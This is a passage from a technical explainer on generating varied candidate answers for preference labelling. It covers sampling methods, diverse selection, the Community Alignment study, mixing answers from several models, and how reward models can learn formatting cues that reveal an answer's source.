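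$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

Values of $T$ above 1 flatten the distribution. Suppose the first word of a reply to the panicking presenter determines whether the reply will be warm (probability 0.9) or blunt (0.1). Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the odds of a warm reply from 9:1 to 3:1.

But the setting also flattens the word probabilities at every later step. Suppose that at one of these steps, one word fits and has probability 0.99, while 100 words that don't fit share the remaining 0.01.

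| Temperature | Replies that open warmly | Chance of a stray word at the later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 75% | 50% |

At a temperature of 2, two replies would still be of the same kind 62.5% of the time, and many replies would be gibberish. Some distributions are even harder to flatten. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. If paper and scissors share the rest equally, the model would still choose rock 88% of the time at a temperature of 2.

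Top-p sampling reduces this problem by drawing only from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.95$, it keeps both openings and drops all the stray words. A developer could raise the temperature to 2 after this step and get blunt openings a quarter of the time. With $p = 0.9$, however, the group contains only the warm opening, so the blunt one never appears. But if the software applies the temperature before top-p, a $p$ of 0.95 keeps about 90 of the 100 stray words.

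Neither setting requires extra computation, but *Intent Factored Generation* notes that methods that work token by token often produce only paraphrases of one response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not steadily increase the range of values expressed in a model's answers.

A less familiar method, described in *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022), coordinates the draws instead of making them independently. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible answers, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then places evenly spaced points on the line, shifts them all by the same random amount, and generates the answers on which they land. If blunt answers occupy a single stretch of length 0.1, ten points always include exactly one of them, whereas ten independent draws miss them 35% of the time. Each answer keeps its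 usual probability, and the computer can generate the selected answers in parallel. The gain is small for small sets. With four points, the chance of including a blunt answer is 40%, compared with 34% for independent draws.

### Diverse beam search

Beam search looks for likely answers instead of drawing them at random. It keeps the $B$ most probable partial answers, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best $B$. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Diverse Beam Search* that most of the finished answers tend to grow from a single partial answer, so they differ only slightly.

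Their remedy splits the $B$ partial answers into groups and penalises each group for repeating the groups before it. In the simplest version, a group scores the next word $w$ as

$$\ln p(w) - \lambda\, n(w),$$

where $n(w)$ is the number of times earlier groups used that word at the same position, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose each of four groups holds one answer and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The warm opening starts with a lead of $\ln 9$, or 2.2. The second and third groups incur penalties of 0.8 and 1.6, which are too small to overcome this, so they also open warmly. The fourth has a penalty of 2.4 and opens bluntly.

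The groups can run almost in parallel, so a $T$-word answer with $G$ groups takes about $T + G$ steps, compared with $T \times G$ for a method that runs one search after another. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that penalties between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most of their tasks, which included image captioning and translation. Stronger penalties could produce ungrammatical text.

The simple penalty also easily misses near-copies, because an extra word near the beginning of one answer shifts its later words out of line with the other's. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) compares short sequences of words instead, and reports more varied translations with little loss of quality. Both methods require access to the model's token probabilities. Their outputs also aren't random samples from the policy, so the mix of answers doesn't show what the policy usually writes.

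### Keeping a dissimilar few

A developer can instead sample a large pool of answers and choose a varied set from it. If 90% of a policy's answers are warm, only 18% of random pairs contain both a warm answer and one that isn't. A pool of 16 contains both kinds 81% of the time, and a good selection rule will then pick one of each.

Suppose the pool has four answers. A and B are warm near-copies, C is blunt, and D is a timetable for the evening. Their similarities are:

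| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 |

Farthest-point choice starts with one answer and adds others one at a time. At each step, it finds each remaining answer's closest match among those already chosen, then adds the answer whose closest match is least similar to it. Starting from A, it picks C, whose similarity to A is only 0.30. Next, B's closest match is A at 0.95 and D's is C at 0.60, so it picks D. The rule is quick, but the result depends on the starting point. A developer who wanted two answers and started from D would get D and A, even though A and C are less similar.

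The determinant scores a whole set at once. For two answers with similarity $s$, it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2,$$

so A and B score 0.10 and A and C score 0.91. For three answers with similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the determinant is $1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$.

| Set | Determinant |
|---|---|
| A, C, D | 0.48 |
| B, C, D | 0.45 |
| A, B, C | 0.08 |
| A, B, D | 0.07 |

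Any set that includes both near-copies scores close to zero. If each answer is an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, the determinant is the squared volume of the box the arrows span. Two arrows pointing in almost the same direction make the box almost flat, so its volume is close to zero.

A developer can take the highest-scoring set or sample sets with probabilities proportional to their determinants, which is called a determinantal point process. In this pool, a pair chosen uniformly at random would be A and B about 17% of the time. Determinant sampling, a form of negatively correlated sampling, chooses that pair 2.5% of the time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this method to choose questions for people, with separate settings for how strongly to favor variety and how much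 weight to give each question's usefulness.

Selection should give some weight to quality because the answer least like the others is often the broken one. Either rule would select a refusal or a reply in the wrong language. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) therefore selects for both variety and quality before collecting any labels.

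Generating extra answers costs little compared with paying people to judge them. At $28 an hour, a judgement that takes three minutes costs $1.40, while sixteen answers of 300 tokens each would cost about 5 cents at $10 per million tokens. However, choosing among the generated answers can't provide a kind of answer that the model didn't generate.

### Training on dissimilar pairs

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether dissimilar pairs make better training data. Their first experiment used Reddit posts with three or four comments each and took readers' votes as the preference labels. They chose one pair of comments from each post and trained three small models by direct preference optimisation. They then measured how much each model's implied reward favoured the preferred comment in test pairs.

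| Pair chosen from each post | Phi-1.5 | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Most dissimilar | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| One from each of two clusters | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |

Choosing the most similar pair clearly hurt results, but choosing the most dissimilar pair was hardly better than choosing at random. The best results came from grouping the comments into two clusters and taking the comment nearest the centre of each. This suggests that avoiding near-copies matters more than maximising the distance between answers. However, a model with a larger margin doesn't necessarily rank more pairs correctly.

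A second experiment compared the less similar half of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the more similar half. That data has one pair per prompt, so the two halves had different prompts as well as different answers. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 trained on the dissimilar half to its starting model 72% of the time on harmlessness and 80% on helpfulness, compared with 66% and 78% for the similar half. With 100 test prompts, the standard error was more than four percentage points, so chance could explain these gaps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also estimate, from how quickly the margins grew, that dissimilar pairs would reduce the labelling work by 28% to 65%.

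They attribute the advantage to fewer labelling errors, because GPT-4 disagreed with the original labels more often on similar pairs. But two careful judges will also often disagree when people are almost evenly divided, as they tend to be between nearly identical answers. In either case, one vote on such a pair is weak evidence of which kind of answer people prefer.

A dataset can be repetitive even if the two answers in each pair differ. For example, ten thousand pairs might all contrast a warm answer with a blunt one. *ActiveDPO* (2025) addresses this repetition by choosing pairs for which the current reward estimate is uncertain, which favours pairs unlike those already labelled.

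### Asking for several answers at once

The methods so far depend on what the policy produces when asked for one answer. If the prompt asks for several different answers in one reply, each answer can also depend on the ones before it. For example, if the first answer is warm with probability 0.9, and a warm first answer lowers the chance of a warm second one from 0.9 to 0.4, at least 54% of pairs will have one warm answer and one that isn't, compared with 18% for independent draws.

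Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling and tested it in the study behind the Community Alignment dataset. They first asked what variety people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each.

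The study used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include diversity and participation in decisions. For each prompt, three answers were hand-picked to cover both ends of a dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

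People within each country varied widely, but the countries resembled one another. The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Almost all of their English answers were secular-rational and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the hand-picked answers, which skewed the options towards those values. People chose the default 35% of the time in India and up to 61% in the United States. Many were evidently content with what a model normally writes, whether for its values or for some other quality. Including those choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

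The researchers then generated some sets of four answers by ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, and others by giving the model a single instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values", without saying which values.

| At least one answer in the set expresses | Ordinary sampling | One request for four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

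One prompt reads "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four ordinary samples, GPT-4o agreed each time and asked about the user's thoughts or the task they were avoiding. When asked for four answers together, it welcomed the break in one, offered to talk through the task in another, suggested working for five minutes first in a third, and praised slowing down in the last.

### Learning values from the two kinds of set

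More varied sets are useful only if a model can learn more from the labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to build candidate sets by each method for prompts from the PRISM dataset. GPT-4o, rather than a person, then picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers trained models on these labels and used GPT-4o again to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

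These are the win rates after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Target value | Ordinary sampling, 8B / 70B | Negatively correlated sampling, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 81% / 85% |

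Across the fine-tuning methods, win rates rose from near chance to roughly 70–90%. Win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already expressed them. PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did much worse than negatively correlated answers from a single model. Showing a model ten chosen answers as examples, without further training, was less reliable than fine-tuning and did not teach the smaller model survival values.

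With ordinary sampling, the judge often had to choose among answers that expressed the same values, and the researchers broke ties at random. Many labels were therefore noise, and collecting more labels would not have helped much.

Using one judge for both labelling and testing isolates the effect of the candidate sets. Even if the judge misunderstands traditional values, a model should be able to learn the same misunderstanding. But the judge applied one criterion every time, while people also care about accuracy, length and tone, so the gains with human labels could be much smaller. Zhang, Milli and colleagues say their evidence for the new method is weaker than their evidence against the old one, because they tested only these two dimensions of values.

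### The Community Alignment dataset

Human labels come from the dataset released with the study, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four answers, with instructions to rely on personal opinion rather than a company's standards. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations.

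At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap lets researchers tell a divided population from a careless annotator, which is impossible with one label per prompt. The developers also removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. But the annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, and they were more educated than the populations they came from.

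Varied sets can also prevent vote splitting from reversing a majority's preference, because a set with two answers of each kind splits both groups' votes to the same degree. The dataset doesn't guarantee this balance. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three answers generated together and a default answer generated separately. If the default resembled one of the other three, those two could split their supporters' votes. In later turns, the model generated all four answers together, which should make near-copies less common.

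### Verbalized sampling and newer methods

In verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a model for, say, five responses and its estimate of how likely each one is. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but that when asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives something closer to the range it learned before post-training. Developers can increase variety further by asking only for responses that the model rates as less than 0.10 probable.

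On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased variety in meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. It also preserved more variety during post-training. For poems from one open model, the variety score of single answers fell from 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, while the score with verbalized sampling stayed near 30%. The base model scored 45.4%.

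People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also saw a difference:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When generating 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request and 87.2% when asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

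The stated probabilities also don't match how often the policy gives each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for naming each US state were close to the states' frequencies in a large text collection, even though models asked for one state kept naming California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) treats this mismatch as a general failing, as its title indicates. A developer therefore can't use the stated probabilities to tell how often the policy would give an answer.

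Other methods have the model plan before it writes. *Intent Factored Generation* samples a few keywords or a short summary at a high temperature, then writes the answer from that plan. The second stage can use a lower temperature, which avoids the stray words in the earlier example. *SimpleStrat* has the model divide the possible answers into groups and samples from each. *SimpleStrat* reports up to five times the coverage on questions with many valid answers. If the model put warm and blunt replies in separate groups, a developer could include one of each in every pair, even if the policy rarely writes blunt replies.

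Researchers disagree about how far such changes can go without retraining. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to sampling and prompting were not enough for book reviews and code, and traced the problem to alignment training. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that adjusting token probabilities can't reliably fix the problem, and intervenes in the model's internal states instead. *PRISM* (2026), a method unrelated to the dataset of that name, lets users increase variety on demand. Community Alignment's results show that a simple prompt can help a great deal, but 40% of its sets still had no traditional answer.

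### The price of forced variety

An unusual answer may be less well written than the model's usual one. Suppose people are evenly divided between warm and blunt advice, but the blunt answer is clumsy enough to lower its score by 0.5. It will win only 38% of the votes, and a reward model could learn that people dislike bluntness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that both plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less in larger models. Quality also fell when they asked for too many answers in one call, so they usually asked for five and repeated the request.

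The difference between the answers can also become too obvious. A model asked for diverse values may write caricatures, such as one reply that talks only about prayer and another that talks only about statistics. Annotators may then reject an answer because it is exaggerated, even if they share its values. To prevent this, the instructions for Community Alignment forbade openings that announce a perspective and required each answer to make sense on its own. Even so, votes between very different answers reveal little about the smaller choices a policy makes most of the time, such as whether to suggest one practice run or two.

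Finally, annotators may spend their time on answers the policy would almost never give. How much this matters depends on how rare the answers are. Suppose 60% of people prefer an unusual kind of answer, and the reward model learns this correctly. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the policy gave it 1% of the time before training, its share rises to 37%, so the labels are well worth collecting, but if the policy gave it once in a million answers, its share rises only to about one in 17,000, and the labels have almost no effect.

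A developer with access to token probabilities can check this by calculating the probability that the policy writes each listed answer in response to the ordinary prompt. Total probability falls as an answer gets longer, so the fair comparison is with ordinary samples of similar length. Answers much less likely than those samples are poor candidates for labelling, unless the developer also plans to make them more common by fine-tuning the policy on them.

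## Drawing candidate answers from several models

A developer can also vary a candidate set by taking its answers from different models. This usually makes the answers less alike, but Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often write similar answers too. Mixing models also creates a risk that the reward model will learn to favour the typical length and layout of whichever model's answers people usually prefer.

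### What published pipelines compare

For InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine of its own models' answers at a time, which sped up collection. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the answers in the harmlessness data Anthropic released in 2022. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early form of mixing, in which people chose between answers from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures to increase variety.

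UltraFeedback (2023) drew four models from a pool of 17 for each prompt and had a language model judge their answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) updated that recipe with newer models and compared some of its own model's answers with theirs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for prompts with images, people compared answers from a pool of strong recent models, and that Meta changed the pool every week.

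Some recent recipes label pairs without a judge. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, paired each answer from a small model with one from an even smaller model in the same family and counted the larger model's answer as preferred. They estimated that GPT-4o's judgements in the Tulu 3 recipe cost about $10,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs of this kind with pairs that a GPT model judged. *TaP* (2025) collects answers from 65 models and keeps five of them. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses five answers of deliberately uneven quality, four from Qwen2.5 models and one from Llama 3.1.

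| Pipeline | Answers per prompt | Models | Two answers from one model? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 4–9 | OpenAI's own | Yes | Faster labelling |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data (2022) | 2 | Mainly one | Usually | Harmless answers |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | 2 | Two variants of one model | No | Variety |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 4 | 17 | No | Variety |
| PRISM (2024) | Up to 4 | 21 | Not in the opening turn | Covering people's different values |
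| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, image prompts (2024) | 2 | A changing pool | Not usually | Models with different characteristics |
| *Tulu 3* (2024) | 4 | A pool, plus its own model | No | Newer models and some of its own answers |
| Geng and colleagues (2025) | 2 | Two sizes from one family | No | Avoiding strong models and judges |
| *Olmo 3*, unjudged pairs (2025) | 2 | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | No | A clear gap in quality |
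| *TaP* (2025) | 5 | 65 | No | Variety at a lower labelling cost |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) | 5 | 4 | One pair | Answers of varying quality |

The entries from 2022 and 2023 are dated because their models are obsolete, although developers still reuse UltraFeedback's prompts. People still label some new datasets, such as *IndoPref* (2025), which has 4,099 pairs of Indonesian answers from five models. But most research on mixing answers from different models relies on labels from a language model or a rule about model size, so its results may not fully apply to human choices.

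### How a reward model can learn the source

Suppose model A uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and model B uses them in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well this habit alone predicts the label if A's answer always wins. The prediction is that the answer with bullet points won, with a coin toss if both answers have them or neither does. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two shares, the prediction is right with probability

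$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_A - p_B|.$$

In this example that is 75%. Only A's answer has bullet points in 56% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.7$), and the coin toss is right in half of the 38% of pairs where the answers match. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

The formula fits recipes in which model size decides every label. When people choose instead, the bias is weaker but remains. Suppose people prefer A's answer 70% of the time because its advice is better, and don't care about bullet points. The gap between the shares is then multiplied by $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$, and bullet points predict the label 60% of the time. A reward model that can't fully recognise good advice will score answers partly on their bullet points.

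A marker can predict the label within each type of prompt even if both models use it equally often across the dataset. For example, if half the prompts are about maths, and A uses the marker in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its other answers while B does the reverse, each model uses it in half its answers overall. Within each half of the prompts, the marker still predicts a size-based label 90% of the time. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn both patterns.

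Drawing candidate answers from many models weakens such links when a habit appears in the preferred answer in some pairs and in the rejected answer in others. It doesn't weaken them if the better models share the habit, for instance because stronger models generally write longer answers.

Curci and colleagues found that in real pairs, the larger Qwen3 or Gemma 2 model wrote the longer answer 81–87% of the time. In a dataset that drew on many models and used a judge, the preferred answer was longer only 55% of the time. Formatting also distinguished preferred from rejected answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on formatting features of answers to school maths problems, leaving length out. It ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

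They then trained models on both kinds of data with direct preference optimisation. For a small OLMo 2 model, the judged multi-model data raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 percentage points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. During training, models ranked the single-pair answers correctly far more often, which suggests they had learned an easy clue that didn't make them better.

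That comparison changes both the number of models and the use of a judge. A fairer test drew answers from nine models without a judge and used benchmark results to decide which model's answer counted as preferred. Three of the four trained models gained more than they had from single pairs. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Mistral 7B did not benefit, and all four still gained much less than they had from the judged data, so a wider pool helps somewhat but can't replace judging each answer.

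Other results are more favourable to single pairs. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and its 1.5-billion-parameter relative, and the trained model matched Tulu 3 across 11 benchmarks. *Olmo 3* reports that early attempts to improve the judged recipe with a newer judge and newer models hurt performance. These studies used different starting models and prompts than Curci and colleagues did, so it's unclear when the gap in quality between two models matters more than differences in how they answer.

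Geng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. The model used 5.9 headings on average before training and 81.1 afterwards. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average after training was only 6.1. A small difference in layout can therefore have a large effect if the preferred answer always differs in the same way.

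Length and format are sometimes relevant, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences in length or detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and differences in format in 20% and 32%. Many people care about length and format but have different preferences. The reward models in the study often predicted a clear winner even when annotators disagreed. If one model always supplies the longer answer and annotators prefer its answers for other reasons, it can look as if people generally prefer longer answers, even though they are divided on length.

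One way to check what a reward model has learned is to change a writing habit in an answer while keeping the content the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this by, for example, padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. It also adds training pairs in which the altered answer is labeled as worse, to stop the habit from predicting the preferred label.

### Training on a model's own samples

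If both answers come from the same policy, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are equal. Bullet points then predict the label only if annotators care about them or about something that tends to accompany them. But two samples from one policy are often nearly identical.

Wang and colleagues compared these options by training six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts at a time, changing only where the answers came from and how the preferred one was picked. A model's average score on five general tests changed by no more than about two percentage points. The source of the answers affected safety much more. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests to which the trained model gave a fully harmful answer, according to GPT-4o.

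| Source of the answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Six models of similar size | 39% | 26% | 3% |
| Eleven models, including GPT-4o | 25% | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-4o's answer always preferred to the model's own | 53% | 56% | 30% |

The top three rows give the fairest comparison because a reward model picked the best and worst answers in all of them. The model's own samples did best, although the differences for Mistral are small enough to be due to chance. In the bottom row, the individual answers also weren't judged, so the poor results there don't come from mixing alone.

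Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from those of the model being trained almost perfectly, and that training on those pairs reached a near-zero error within a few steps. Evening out length and formatting doesn't guarantee that a model can no longer recognise the source. When they tried this with Llama 2 7B, on data that paired the original dataset's preferred answers with the model's own samples, matching the average lengths only lowered the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 49%, and deleting formatting marks raised it to 60%.

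Training on a model's own answers also worked better in translation-related work. *CroCo* (2026), which trains models in several languages, reports that EuroLLM-9B improved on its starting point in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own answers. When it learned from the answers of the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes this to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but the two effects are hard to separate because the models differ in size.

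Another reason to use recent samples is that a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes next. *Llama 2* notes that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy changes, so Meta collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round of training. The model that a reward model starts from also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy. Several that scored well on the benchmark did little to improve the policy because they had started from a different model than the policy did. The benchmark predicted performance well when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 finished answers.

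### Sampling from adjusted versions of the policy

A developer can also generate pairs from two modified versions of the policy. The answers stay fairly close to what the policy writes, but they don't come from the same distribution.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, draw some pairs from the current policy $\pi$ as usual. For the rest, they take one answer from each of

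$$\pi_{\text{forward}} \propto \pi^{3/2}\,\pi_0^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\text{back}} \propto \pi^{1/2}\,\pi_0^{1/2},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The forward version exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other version partly undoes it. Suppose training has raised the share of warm replies from 60% to 90%. Treating each kind of reply as a single answer, the forward version is warm 96% of the time and the other 79%. About 24% of these pairs contain one warm reply and one blunt one, compared with 18% for ordinary sampling.

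PILAF, a later method from Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, uses the same idea with a smaller adjustment:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi^{1+\beta}\,\pi_0^{-\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi^{1-\beta}\,\pi_0^{\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the usual penalty strength. Half of the pairs come from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, and half from the policy itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two versions would be warm 91.5% and 88.3% of the time. The share of mixed pairs would hardly change, at 18.2%, so PILAF does not solve the problem of near-copies.

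Its purpose is to make training on the labels increase the reward that people actually care about. When Bradley–Terry misjudges a score gap $x$ by a small amount, the predicted win probability changes by that amount times

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}}.$$

This slope is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.105 for a gap of 2, so training corrects errors on one-sided pairs more slowly. PILAF's theoretical version scales the probability of drawing a pair in proportion to $2 + e^x + e^{-x}$, which cancels the slope. Compared with ordinary sampling, this makes pairs with a gap of 2 about 2.4 times as common relative to even pairs. Feng and colleagues prove that each training step then moves the policy in almost exactly the direction that most increases the true reward minus the penalty.

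They also work out that the amount the model can learn from a single label is proportional to $p(1-p)g^2$, where $p$ is the chance that one answer wins and $g$ is the difference between the two answers' effects on the model's parameters. For near-copies, $p$ is close to one half, which is ideal, but $g$ is close to zero. The model learns most from pairs whose answers are about equally good but differ in content.

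Shi and colleagues prove that a mixture of this kind can also speed up training. They assume exact calculations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate adjustable score for each answer. After $T$ steps, the error in any score gap is at most $0.588^T$ if every answer is equally likely to appear, and at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with their mixture. After five steps, these limits are about 0.07 and less than a millionth. With noisy labels, they prove only that the error falls quickly to roughly the level of the noise.

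The practical gains are smaller. On one set of test prompts, Shi and colleagues' method beat the starting model 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for ordinary sampling from the current policy. On another, the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. PILAF did better in Feng and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they collected labels in rounds, it matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, although generating each pair took 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

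Both studies used a reward model in place of annotators and turned its scores into labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. Similarity between answers therefore couldn't affect how decisive a simulated vote was. It is still unknown whether the methods keep their advantage with human annotators, whose choices may depend on how alike the answers are.

### Three relatives and an outsider

Using four models doesn't prevent vote splitting if three of them write the same kind of answer. If 60% of annotators prefer that kind and divide evenly among the three answers, each gets 20% of the votes. The fourth answer then wins with 40%, although most annotators prefer the other kind. The same reversal occurred in Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

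Sets with four Qwen2.5 answers and one Llama answer could be even more lopsided. If people picked one favourite from such a set and the Qwen answers were near-copies of equal merit, those four would split their votes evenly, so together they would need more than 80% of the votes for each to outscore Llama's. In practice, those Qwen models differ a lot in size, so some of their answers will be clearly better than others and the votes won't divide evenly.

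Drawing models at random doesn't solve the problem when one family dominates the pool. Suppose six of eight models are related, and a developer draws four different models for each prompt. Then 57% of sets contain three related models and one unrelated model, and 21% contain two of each. If votes split completely within each group, the kind of answer the related models give needs 68% support to score higher. Experiments by Bakshi and colleagues suggest that splitting is usually far from complete, so the true threshold is probably lower.

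Counting model names also misses near-copies from different companies. A bigger pool doesn't guarantee variety either. PRISM's 21 models were less useful for teaching values than one model asked for four different answers at once. For each prompt, *TaP* instead groups 65 answers into five clusters by embedding and keeps the answer nearest each cluster's centre, except that GPT-4's answer always represents the cluster it falls in. This stops a large model family from filling the set merely because it has many members. But the method always produces five clusters, even if there are only two kinds of answer, so some of the chosen answers may still be near-copies.

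### Balancing a set by kind of answer

These rules apply when the labels are meant to show which kind of answer people prefer.

1. Pool the answers from all the models and sort them into kinds, as in the earlier audit. Treat near-copies as one kind, whichever models wrote them.

2. Show each kind equally often within a set, so that votes split to the same degree on both sides. If only one blunt answer is available, show it with one warm answer and leave out the other two.

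3. Have each model supply each kind about equally often. If model A writes every warm answer and model B every blunt one, the labels can't distinguish a taste for warmth from a taste for A's bullet points. A model that rarely writes bluntly may need a prompt asking it to.

4. Check the balance separately for each type of prompt, such as maths, coding and personal advice, because a model's habits can change from one to another.

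5. Limit differences that the labels aren't meant to teach. *Olmo 3* keeps the two answers in its chat pairs within 100 tokens of each other. This would be a mistake for prompts where the right length is part of what people are judging.

6. Include fresh answers from the current policy, and compare some of them with each other. If they appear only beside answers from a stronger model, they will nearly always lose, and the reward model may learn to penalise the policy's style along with its mistakes.

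## Choosing a label format and a model to fit

After choosing the candidate answers, a developer must decide what to ask annotators and which formula will turn their judgments into scores. These decisions depend on each other. The same annotators judging the same three answers can appear to prefer warm answers or blunt ones, depending on how the developer records their choices and fits a model to them.

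### Five ways to record and fit one preference

The candidates are again two warm near-copies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a blunt answer, $y_3$. As before, 60% of annotators prefer warmth, 40% prefer bluntness, and none has a preference between the two warm answers.

If annotators compare the answers in separate pairs, the warm answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ each beat the blunt answer $y_3$ 60% of the time, and each beats the other half the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits all three win rates exactly when both warm answers score $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, higher than the blunt one.

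Full rankings give the same result if the developer splits them into pairs. People who like warmth rank $y_3$ last and everyone else ranks it first, so $y_1$ is above $y_3$ in 60% of the rankings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that developers often split rankings this way.

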